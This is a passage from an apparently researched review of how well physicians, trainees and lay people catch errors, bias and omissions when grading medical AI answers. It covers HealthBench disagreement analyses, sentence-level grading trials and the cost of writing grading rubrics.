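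Experiments provide much less evidence about omissions. Every planted error in *MEDEC* replaces one thing with another, so the doctors never had to notice that something was missing. *MedErrBench* (2026), a later collection of medical errors, criticises *MEDEC*'s narrow range of error types. The published counts from the emergency trial cover additions and abbreviations. Biro's faulty drafts did include omissions, and physicians missed the errors in each of the four drafts about equally often. This suggests that the omissions were not much harder to catch than the false statements, though four drafts are too few to establish that.

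The lack of evidence matters because omissions are common. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained hallucinations and 10% contained inaccuracies. In feedback that Stanford University (2026) published on 100 AI-assisted discharge summaries, the figures were 25% for omissions, 2% for hallucinations and 20% for inaccuracies. The tasks and tools differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but omissions were the most common fault in both. The true rates may be higher, since the figures include only what reviewers noticed.

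Clinicians know enough to recognise an omission, but they still have to think of it unprompted. A general practitioner who is asked whether the flu answer warns about cold remedies will immediately say no. If asked only whether the answer is safe, the same practitioner may notice the wrong dosing interval and mark the answer down without ever thinking of the missing warning.

Clinicians can also disagree about whether an omission matters. One Stanford summary stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. One physician thought the omission was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*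 also cites only moderate agreement among evaluators on the type and clinical risk of hallucinations.

### When errors are rare

Participants in these experiments encountered errors far more often than most graders would. Half of the responses in Zhou's experiment were faulty, as were about half of the texts in *MEDEC* and 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment. A grader reading answers from a good model may go through dozens of sound ones before reaching a serious error.

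People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. After a long run of harmless bags, searchers expect the next one to be harmless too, so they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. In signal detection terms, their criterion for raising an alarm becomes stricter even if their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stays the same.

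The same thing probably happens with medical prose, but none of these experiments compared a batch with many errors to a batch with few, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect. If it does happen, the detection rates above are higher than we should expect in routine grading.

When errors are rare, false alarms also outnumber correct flags. Suppose the less accurate of the two *MEDEC* doctors, who had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 72%, graded 1,000 answers, 20 of them faulty. The doctor would catch 14 faulty answers and wrongly flag 274 sound ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. A grader who learns that nearly all of their flags are wrong has good reason to flag fewer answers.

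In a hybrid design, this problem is likely to be worst in the random audit. In the invented example from the start, 24% of the answers the student flagged were faulty, but only about 2% of those the student passed. A general practitioner who knows that a batch contains only passed answers has little reason to expect errors, and overlooking them makes the estimated error rate too low. Mixing audited answers with flagged ones, without labelling them, might keep the general practitioner alert.

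### From clinical work to grading

The experiments can be compared by what they asked clinicians to do.

| Experiment | Task | Source of the text | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, as described by PcMED Project | Edit and send replies to patients | AI drafts | About 33% |
| Emergency trial, as described by Yesil | Edit and sign discharge documents | Open-weight model | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong abbreviations |
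| Junior clinicians, as described by Ashoo | Simulated patient encounters | GPT-4o | 15.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Judge answers and explanations | GPT-4o | 26% |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Find and correct errors in notes | People, with planted errors | About 71% and 81% |

If distraction were the main problem, clinicians whose only job was to judge the text should have done clearly better than those doing clinical work. The two *MEDEC* doctors did, but Zhou's trainees did worse than Biro's physicians. Differences in experience and material could explain either result, so the comparison does not show how much it helps to tell clinicians to look for errors.

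A study at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, offers better evidence that a dedicated review catches more errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that researchers piloted AI-written hospital summaries on 100 admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones. Attending physicians who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones, so they evidently saw problems that the residents had left in. But attending physicians are more senior than residents, so their experience may explain the improvement as much as the dedicated review does.

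The time spent checking also matters. A well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, according to Clinical Trials Arena. A short answer to a patient takes far less time to check than a summary of a medical record, but an expert who grades an answer every five minutes may still be working more like Biro's physicians than like those labellers, regardless of the instructions.

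The figures from clinical work are therefore poor estimates of how often expert graders will miss errors. Biro's two-thirds miss rate comes from physicians who were replying to patients, and a grader with clear instructions and enough time should do better. Graders will probably fall short of the 82% catch rate for unsupported additions, because they have no patient or chart to compare the answer with.

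The difficulty with plausible errors is more likely to carry over to grading, because asking people to look for errors does not give them the knowledge they need to recognize them. Zhou's trainees missed most faulty responses even though their only task was to judge them. The *MEDEC* doctors missed between 20% and 30% of the errors, although about half the texts contained one. Cecil and Freedman's paid reviewers, some of them medical professionals, also missed most errors while grading.

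The findings on automation bias are harder to apply to grading, because the physicians in Pakistan were using AI advice to reach their own diagnoses, whereas a grader doesn't need the answer's help. A fluent answer could still sway a grader who reads it before thinking about the question. Graders could also be suspicious of AI-written answers. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew that an AI had written the answers rated them lower than physicians who did not. An evaluator could ask experts to list the essential points of a good answer before reading the model's, but none of these experiments tested that.

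The choice of model also limits the conclusions. GPT-4o, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, wrote the text in Zhou's study, in the study of junior clinicians and, apart from the planted errors, in the trial in Pakistan. Its higher error rate does not by itself distort the detection rates, because they count only faulty answers, but a change in the kind of error would. If newer models invent less but still leave things out, omissions will make up a larger share of the errors graders face, and these are the errors with the least evidence.

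## Comparisons of different people grading the same material

The experiments above relied on errors that researchers had planted or already knew about. Other studies give the same material to different people and compare their grades. These studies show where non-experts and experts differ, and how much an answer's grade depends on which physician reads it, but without a list of known errors they usually can't show who is right.

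### Consumers, equity experts and physicians judging bias

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) examined medical answers by Med-PaLM 2, a now-outdated Google model, for bias that could lead to unfair differences in health. Such bias could be a stereotype, a statement that is wrong for some groups of people, or a failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

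Three groups judged answers to the same 240 questions. Of these, 140 were ordinary medical questions and 100 came from a collection designed to provoke biased answers. The groups were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts from fields such as epidemiology and social work, and 262 US consumers with no professional training in medicine or health equity. Five of the equity experts also had medical training. Each consumer judged three answers drawn at random. The table covers the 238 answers that all three groups rated.

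| Group | Individual ratings reporting bias | Answers biased by majority vote | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 43% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

Consumers may have noticed bias that physicians overlooked, or reported bias that wasn't there. Pfohl and colleagues had no reference verdicts to check this against. They suggest that consumers brought a wider range of perspectives, and may also have reported bias out of caution when a question was beyond their expertise.

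The low alpha values are a reason not to rely on any one consumer's flag. The consumers' alpha was 0.02, meaning they hardly agreed more than chance on which answers were biased, even though many of them reported some biased answers. The experts' values are also low. Two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, but mainly because both nearly always said "no bias".

A smaller test suggests that the experts did miss some problems. Five physicians and five equity experts judged answers to nine questions about racial misconceptions in medicine. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Consumers did not rate these answers, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

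The gap between the expert groups also depended on the questions. On a larger set of questions designed to provoke bias, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of ratings and equity experts in 12.6%.

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68.3% of their ratings, compared with 43.2% for those aged 35 to 44 and 21.7% for those 65 and over. Black participants were significantly more likely to report bias than White participants, while men and women did not differ significantly. An evaluator who recruits students could therefore measure about three times as much bias in the same answers as one who recruits pensioners.

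### Crowd workers and medical experts labelling trial abstracts

Lay people reported more than experts when judging bias, but found less than experts in technical text. In *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*, Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018) had people label about 5,000 clinical trial abstracts to create a collection called EBM-NLP. Annotators highlighted the words that described each trial's participants, interventions (the treatments compared) and outcomes.

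At least three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk marked each abstract. Two medical students supplied the expert labels for 200 of the abstracts. The students had more training than the crowd, but would count as non-experts if grading clinical answers. But some crowd workers said they were nurses or had other medical training.

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019), a study of which abstracts to send to experts, compared agreement within each group. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two people's markings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows these figures beside Nye and colleagues' comparison of the crowd's majority vote with the expert labels.

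| Text to highlight | Agreement among crowd workers | Agreement among experts | Precision of crowd majority | Recall of crowd majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Interventions | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Outcomes | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Precision is the share of the crowd's highlighted words that an expert had also highlighted. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the experts' highlighted words that the crowd also found. When the crowd marked a word as describing an intervention, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the words that experts marked. Yang and colleagues suspect that workers lacked the knowledge to recognise the words they missed. Sentences that were hard for the crowd tended to be full of jargon and abbreviations, while an easy one mentioned a study "in 80 patients".

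The voting rule partly explains the low recall, because it discards a word that only one of three workers marks. The comparison was also strict, since a word the workers left out counted as missed if even one expert had marked it. Nye and colleagues also combined the workers' markings using a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability and takes account of neighbouring words. This raised recall to between 0.76 and 0.81 but lowered precision to between 0.50 and 0.72.

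In a first pass, where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, it is probably better to send an answer to an expert when any lay reviewer flags it than when a majority do. This would catch more errors, but the expert would also have to read more sound answers. It would not catch errors that no lay reviewer recognises.

The experts also disagreed with each other. The two medical students had a kappa of 0.62 to 0.71. When three freelancers, most of them doctors, labelled the same kinds of text in finer detail, average kappa fell to between 0.50 and 0.59. Highlighting words in an abstract is also easier to define than judging whether an answer is safe, so graders of clinical answers could disagree more.

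### Judgements that non-experts can make in their own right

Lay reviewers do better when they judge something they can see for themselves. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three 2025 models each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians, most of them still in specialist training, and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

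The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for completeness (4.19 out of 5), followed by Claude 4.1 Opus (3.24) and Gemini Pro 2.5 (2.98), and ranked the models in the same order for accuracy. Lay readers trusted ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally (3.98 and 3.91), although the physicians' completeness scores for the two differed by nearly a full point.

Lay readers rated ChatGPT-5 and Gemini similarly only on trust, although Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as showing little separation between models. Lay readers found Gemini's answers easier to understand than ChatGPT-5's (4.20 versus 3.83) but less clear about what to do (3.65 versus 4.36). The second gap was wider than the gap in the physicians' accuracy ratings.

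Among ChatGPT-5's answers, however, those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. An evaluator who asked only lay readers could therefore favour the weaker answers.

Lay people can also judge empathy. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients, clinicians and third parties all tend to rate chatbots' replies as at least as empathetic as physicians'. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, lay people recruited online also rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic. But they gave higher scores to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them, so it is safer to hide the source from graders here too.

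Patients and doctors can disagree about accuracy even when both know the disease well. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists and three patients compared answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease from a patient handbook, written mostly by doctors, with answers from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model. The specialists found the handbook's answers more accurate, while the patients found GPT-3.5's more accurate. Both groups found GPT-3.5's answers more complete.

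The specialists are more likely to be right about accuracy, but the comparison may not have been fair. Yan and colleagues chose patients who had never read the handbook, but they do not mention requiring the same of the doctors, who could have recognised the handbook's answers.

Patients do sometimes see a large difference between chatbots' and physicians' replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a patient panel rated replies to people with cancer. On treatment decisions, panelists judged the chatbot's reply untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of ratings, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. On general patient education, trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. The panelists may have drawn on their knowledge of the illness or reacted to vague wording. The ratings alone cannot show whether the chatbot's replies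 were medically wrong.

Non-experts are therefore the right people to judge whether they understand an answer, whether they know what to do next, and whether it comes across as kind or dismissive. They can also judge whether it stereotypes or ignores people like them, provided the panel includes enough different people. On these points the evaluator wants to measure the reader's reaction, so a physician who finds an answer clear can't overrule a patient who doesn't understand it.

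Lay readers can tell whether a reply dealt with everything they asked, but often not what else it should have covered. If lay and expert reviewers are both asked to rate "completeness", they will therefore be rating different things.

### How much physicians' grades vary

Evaluators use physicians to grade accuracy, missing warnings and harm, but physicians often disagree with one another, and how often they disagree depends on the material. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians grading the same responses agreed 77% of the time on teaching cases from NEJM Healer and 88% on emergency-room cases. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct 80% to 89% of the time, depending on which model had written it.

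Raw percentages like these still need correcting for chance. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked whether a model had labelled health queries sensibly. They agreed on 92% to 95% of the queries, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18, because they found nearly all the labels reasonable and so would have agreed on most of them by chance.

The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria for grading a model's replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a reply met a criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, nearly all graded by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They disagreed on 30% of pairs where the criterion was about asking for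 missing context, and 26% where it was about referring people to emergency care.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the grades goes with each possible source. If each judgement is written as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met", 77% are 1 and 23% are 0. Some of this variation may arise because some physicians are stricter than others on everything they grade, and some because certain criteria are harder to meet, whoever does the grading. Any variation that neither of these accounts for goes into a remainder.

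The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained by either. A grade therefore depends mostly on the particular reply and how that physician judged it.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate how much physicians disagree by treating the 81.8% as noise in their judgement. The model has no separate term for the reply, so this remainder also includes differences in quality that both graders saw. If one reply plainly gives a required warning and another plainly doesn't, two physicians can agree about both, but the difference between the replies is still part of the remainder.

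The dispute rate allows a rough separation. When grades are 0 or 1, the variance among graders of the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree:

0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11

About 61% of the total variance of 0.18 comes from physicians grading the same case differently, and about 39% comes from differences between cases on which they agree. This split corresponds to a kappa of about 0.39, which is modest for graders who only have to choose between "met" and "not met".

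Very little of this disagreement comes from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own specialty disagreed no less often. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

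The 2.4% still matters when an evaluator wants an overall score for a model. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician marks a criterion as met. If one physician grades 1,000 replies, the case-by-case noise mostly averages out, leaving an error of about one point in the pass rate, but the error from that physician's general strictness does not shrink. Dividing the same replies among ten physicians would reduce that error from 6.6 points to about two without adding grading time.

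A small study shows how much the choice of grader can affect how safe models appear. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) automatically deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and collected models' replies. Two clinicians independently judged whether each of 50 replies dealt properly with the missing information. One passed 52% of the replies and the other passed 70%. However, 24 of the 33 distinct questions broke off in the middle of a word and 14 were still answerable, so the clinicians may have disagreed about what a good reply to a truncated question would be.

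### Whether disputes can be foreseen

If evaluators could tell in advance which answers physicians would disagree about, they could pay for a second opinion only on those. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several predictors of disagreement and measured their success by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen disputed case a higher score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

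The first attempt to predict disputes used surface features, such as the length of the reply, the number of words in the criterion and how much the criterion called for a value judgement, and had an AUC of 0.58. If the scores for disputed and undisputed cases follow bell curves of equal width, sending the top-scoring 20% of cases to a second physician would catch about 27% of the disputes, compared with 20% if the cases were picked at random.

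They then tried to predict disagreement from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, but the AUC was 0.485, no better than guessing. Disputed cases evidently don't have a distinctive subject or wording that a general-purpose embedding can capture. Prediction can work better in more uniform tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an AUC of 0.78 for predicting disagreement over photographs of diabetic eye disease.

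Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement between graders. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55.

Disputes were hardly more common, at 13.4%, on questions to which medicine has no settled answer. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on how a reply should handle a patient who has left out something important.

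Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disputes, so most remain unpredictable, but it could still help decide which cases to send to a second physician. Based on the published rates, sending every case with this label would mean sending 40% of the cases and catching about 59% of the disputes. Labelling also takes little work, since each label belongs to a question and covers about 12 cases on average. A non-expert might be able to do some of it, for instance by noting that a question about a dose doesn't give the child's weight, but the study did not test that.

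An evaluator could instead fill in the missing details before anyone grades the answers. That would probably reduce disputes but make the test less realistic, because real patients leave details out.

Asking physicians which questions are difficult looks less promising. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians agreed far less in their ratings of difficulty (alpha = 0.21) than in their verdicts on the answers, so one physician's list of hard questions would differ a good deal from another's.

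### One physician's grade as a standard

Evaluators often measure non-expert reviewers against a single physician's grades. If physicians are often wrong, this comparison can make non-experts look much worse than they are. Suppose every HealthBench case has a right answer and two physicians make mistakes independently and equally often. To disagree on 22% of cases, each physician would have to be wrong on about 12.6% of them. A reviewer who never made a mistake would then agree with each physician on only 87% of cases.

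The distortion is much greater when faulty answers are rare. In the invented example, 50 of the 1,000 answers are faulty, and the student catches 60% of faulty answers and passes 90% of sound ones. A physician with an error rate of 12.6% would correctly mark about 44 answers as faulty and wrongly mark about 120 sound ones. The student would have flagged 38 of these 164 answers, so measured against this physician, the student's sensitivity would appear to be 23% instead of 60%.

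Using the majority verdict of three such physicians would raise the apparent sensitivity to about 37%. That would still be far below the true sensitivity, because nearly half of the majority's flags would be false alarms. Before concluding that non-experts missed an error, evaluators should have someone check whether the expert's flag was justified.

If physicians and students tend to make the same mistakes, the comparison will instead overstate the students' accuracy, because both may pass the same plausible but wrong answer. Two experts can also agree on a wrong answer. The trainee doctors in Zhou and colleagues' experiment typically accepted 74% of faulty responses. If two of them graded independently, they would both accept a faulty response about 55% of the time, disagree about 38% of the time and both reject it only 7% of the time. Calling in a senior doctor only when the two disagreed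 would therefore miss more than half of the faulty responses.

The same physician may grade the same answer differently on another occasion. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how many of the disputes reflect lasting differences of opinion and how many a passing lapse or mood. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline category, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

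Averaging several experts' ratings helps with this kind of inconsistency. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the average rating of five physicians had a reliability of 0.49. The standard formula for the effect of adding raters implies a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician. For lay readers, the figures are 0.50 for the average of ten and about 0.09 for one. The lay and physician panels answered different questions, so these figures don't show that ten lay readers can replace five physicians.

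Few evaluators can afford five physicians per answer, and a second opinion is most worth paying for on borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas used average pass rates as a stand-in for answer quality, and found that physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where nearly everyone passed the answer, compared with 38.5% where the pass rate was below half.

Some of this pattern is circular, because the same grades determined both the pass rate and the disputes. When the researchers excluded each case's own grades, quality explained only 3% of the variation in disputes. The evidence is also stronger for clearly good answers than for clearly bad ones, because the lowest group includes mediocre answers as well as very bad ones. Still, a second physician adds little when an answer is clearly good.

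Nobody knows which answers are borderline until someone has graded them. One option is for the first physician to mark doubtful grades and send only those answers to a second physician. Physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study abstained more often on questions they found difficult, which suggests that they can partly tell when they need help. The second physician should grade without seeing the first grade. If the two disagree, the evaluator needs a third physician, a discussion or a reliable reference, since two conflicting grades have no majority.

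### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to settling disputes between graders, because forcing a single verdict throws away information about how people see an answer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Aroyo and Welty, who argue that disagreement can come from ambiguous content, vague instructions or real differences between annotators, and that it is a mistake to assume that every item has one true label. If a benchmark keeps every grade, its users can tell a model that is plainly wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians.

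The argument is strongest for judgements like bias. In Pfohl and colleagues' study, Black participants reported bias in 59% of their ratings and White participants in 37%. White participants gave well over half of the ratings, so a majority vote would mostly reflect their view and could hide a problem that mattered mainly to Black patients. The researchers also point out that low agreement on such a complex task does not necessarily mean the ratings are poor.

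The case for treating disagreement as a difference of perspective is weaker for medical facts. In HealthBench, physicians did not disagree more where the evidence was unsettled, which suggests that their disputes did not mainly reflect open questions in medicine. Missing context predicted disagreement better, and an evaluator can often supply it. Other disputes arise because one physician overlooked something, and recording these as differences of perspective would leave the errors in the results.

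Evaluators can keep every individual grade and still settle the disputes that have a right answer. Both opinions can stand when two reviewers disagree about whether the flu reply sounds dismissive, but someone should look up the dose if they disagree about whether its timetable exceeds the daily limit for paracetamol.

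## Trials of how the grading task is set

Some disagreement between physicians may come from how the grading task is set. Physicians who give a long answer a single mark have to weigh its good parts against its bad ones, and they may weigh them differently. Evaluators have tried to make the judgement easier by having physicians grade one sentence at a time. They have also tried to save expert time by having physicians write down what a good answer contains, so that someone else can check answers against that description.

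### Whole answers and single sentences

*CQA-Eval* is the most direct trial of sentence-by-sentence grading for medical answers. It used 100 questions that patients had sent to K Health, an online clinical service, along with reference answers by doctors. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, both now outdated, answered the same questions, for a total of 300 answers. The researchers later dropped four Llama answers that broke off mid-sentence.

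Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care graded the answers for 25 dollars an hour, and three of them graded each answer. They used both formats, switching between them in blocks. In the whole-answer format, they rated on a five-point scale whether the answer was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. In the sentence format, they saw the whole answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence on the same three criteria. They rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, which covered most of the text because three quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences.

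| Agreement between physicians on | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

In the combined verdict, an answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as mentioning risks if it mentioned at least one.

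The researchers suggest that a physician can check a factual claim on its own but needs the whole answer to judge relevance. Whether an answer communicates the risks depends on what it leaves out, and highlighting a sentence does not help a physician notice a missing warning. They propose that future studies try checklists of risks.

The higher agreement on correctness may have a lot to do with how the researchers measured it. They used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders choosing at random would use every option equally often. But the physicians found almost everything correct, and the three sources scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 when graded by sentence. Suppose two physicians each pass 97% of answers and fail a random 3%. They would agree on 94% of answers, for a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, the same as for the combined verdict. The real physicians probably did better than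 chance, but the high agreement does not show that they found the same errors.

The format also changed which source looked best. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole, well below the two models, but 0.99 when graded by sentence. The researchers suspect that graders marked the doctors down for brevity. If so, grading by sentence is fairer. But a short answer can also omit something the patient needs. A physician grading the whole answer may have penalized the omission, but one grading by sentence had no way to record it.

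Physicians took an average of 239 seconds to grade a whole answer and 460 seconds to grade it sentence by sentence. At $25 an hour, each physician's grading would cost about $1.66 per answer for the whole-answer format and $3.19 for the sentence format. At the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners, it would cost about $8.64 and $16.60. The physicians found grading by sentence more demanding but less frustrating, and were equally confident in both formats.

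### Grading only some of the sentences

The extra cost disappears if physicians grade fewer sentences, an idea that comes from research on summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had people judge whether summaries of stories and biomedical articles were faithful to the originals. When graders judged one clause at a time instead of the whole summary, the spread between their scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. Scoring a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order as scoring all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order.

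*CQA-Eval* found something similar for medical answers. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. For correctness and risks, they also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did. If grading three sentences takes half of the 460 seconds needed for six, it would cost about $1.60, roughly the same as grading the whole answer once.

The saving is probably smaller in practice. The researchers drew the three sentences from ratings they already had, so no physician worked in the shorter format. A physician must still read the question and the answer, however many sentences are highlighted. Part of the correlation also arises simply because the three sentences are among the six. Even if sentences from the same answer were no more alike than sentences from different answers, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average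 of all six.

Grading three sentences per answer may well be enough to estimate how good a model's answers are on average, but it is not enough to find the dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain one dangerous sentence each, and that every answer has eight sentences. A physician who reads three random sentences per answer has a three in eight chance of seeing the dangerous one. However expert the physician is, about 31 of the 50 dangerous sentences would go unread. The estimated share of dangerous sentences would still be right on average, because they are as common in the sample as in the full text. An evaluator could therefore use the sample to compare two models, but not to decide which answers are safe to send to patients.

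If three physicians each grade a different random sample of an answer's sentences, at least one of them would see the dangerous sentence about 76% of the time, compared with 38% if all three graded the same sample.

Averaging can hide a dangerous sentence even after a physician has found it. An answer with seven sound sentences and one dangerous one still scores 88%. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight but acknowledged that some may matter more than others. Grading for harm requires a rule like the one *CQA-Eval* used for its combined verdict, where an answer fails if any sentence is incorrect.

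Some errors are not contained in any single sentence. "Take two 500 mg tablets at a time" and "You can repeat the dose after four hours" both match the official advice on paracetamol, but without a daily limit they allow 6,000 mg a day. *CQA-Eval* lists dosages among the errors that sentence grading may miss for this reason. Sentence grading would also miss the missing warning about cold remedies.

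A physician looking for serious errors should therefore read the whole answer. Asking the physician which sentence is wrong is still useful, because one of the *MEDEC* doctors was often right that a text contained an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. If the physician has time to read only a few sentences, it would make sense to choose those that mention a dose, a drug or how urgently to seek care. A non-expert could highlight these sentences, but *CQA-Eval* tested only sentences chosen at random.

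### Criteria that physicians write once

Written criteria also save expert time, because a physician works on each question only once, however many answers to it need grading. HealthBench is the best-known example. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped OpenAI develop its 5,000 conversations and their criteria.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Rubrics Fail* that 86% of the criteria were each written by physicians for a single conversation. Another 34 "consensus" criteria were written beforehand, and each applies to any conversation for which at least two thirds of the clinicians consulted agreed it was relevant. Conversations have about 11 criteria on average.

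Each criterion describes one thing an answer should or should not do (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025) and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. About 70% of those criteria described content to include, and 30% described content to avoid. For the flu question, a physician might give 8 points for stating the 4,000 mg limit and 7 for warning about cold remedies, and subtract 10 for advising more than eight 500 mg tablets a day.

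A mistake in a criterion affects every answer graded with it, and a non-expert is unlikely to notice it. Physicians who reviewed a Japanese version of HealthBench for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) flagged 67 items, and roughly a third of the problems came from the original criteria. In one case, a 50-year-old asked which screenings to have. Two criteria rewarded answers for listing screenings for other conditions, while four penalised straying from the question.

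Outright medical errors in the criteria seem to be less common. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared medical guidelines with the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later set based on clinicians' own conversations. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, with manual verification. *GAPS* (2025) proposes generating criteria from guidelines instead, and objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for weighting one point above another.

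### What it costs to write and test a rubric

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, measured the work involved in writing rubrics to grade medical notes. An AI system called Hyperscribe writes these notes from recordings of consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic, with two clinicians working independently on each case.

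A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, typically five. A language model scored each of the two notes three times using the rubric, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed.

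This test shows whether someone else can use the criteria to reproduce the author's judgement. An evaluator could run a similar test with a student, using one good answer and one bad one. But the test is easy to pass because the author saw both notes before writing the rubric and picked them because they differed widely in quality. Graders using a rubric that passes can still miss a single wrong dose in an otherwise good note.

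Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes of clinicians' time, or about 29.50 dollars at 100 dollars an hour. At the speed *CQA-Eval* reports for grading whole answers, grading one answer would cost about 6.65 dollars with a physician paid 100 dollars an hour and 1.20 dollars with a student paid 18. If the rubric let a student replace the physician, it would pay for itself from the sixth answer to the same question. Shah and colleagues used each rubric on 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the software, so writing it cost about 42 cents per note. If patients ask a question only once, a physician might as well grade the answer directly.

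Writing the criteria down also does not settle which physician's view they should express. Graders who apply the same rubric may agree with each other, but a rubric by a different author could produce a different ranking. When two clinicians' rubrics for the same case were used to rank the same ten notes, the median Kendall's tau was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the software version. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics put roughly 70% to 80% of pairs of notes in the same order.

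The researchers also had o3, an OpenAI model, write rubrics for about 2 cents each. For the first four versions of the software, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For the last three, they agreed at least as well, partly because the notes had become so uniformly good that the clinicians' rankings diverged more. The researchers stress that similar rankings do not mean the model's criteria are clinically equivalent. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employs some of the researchers.

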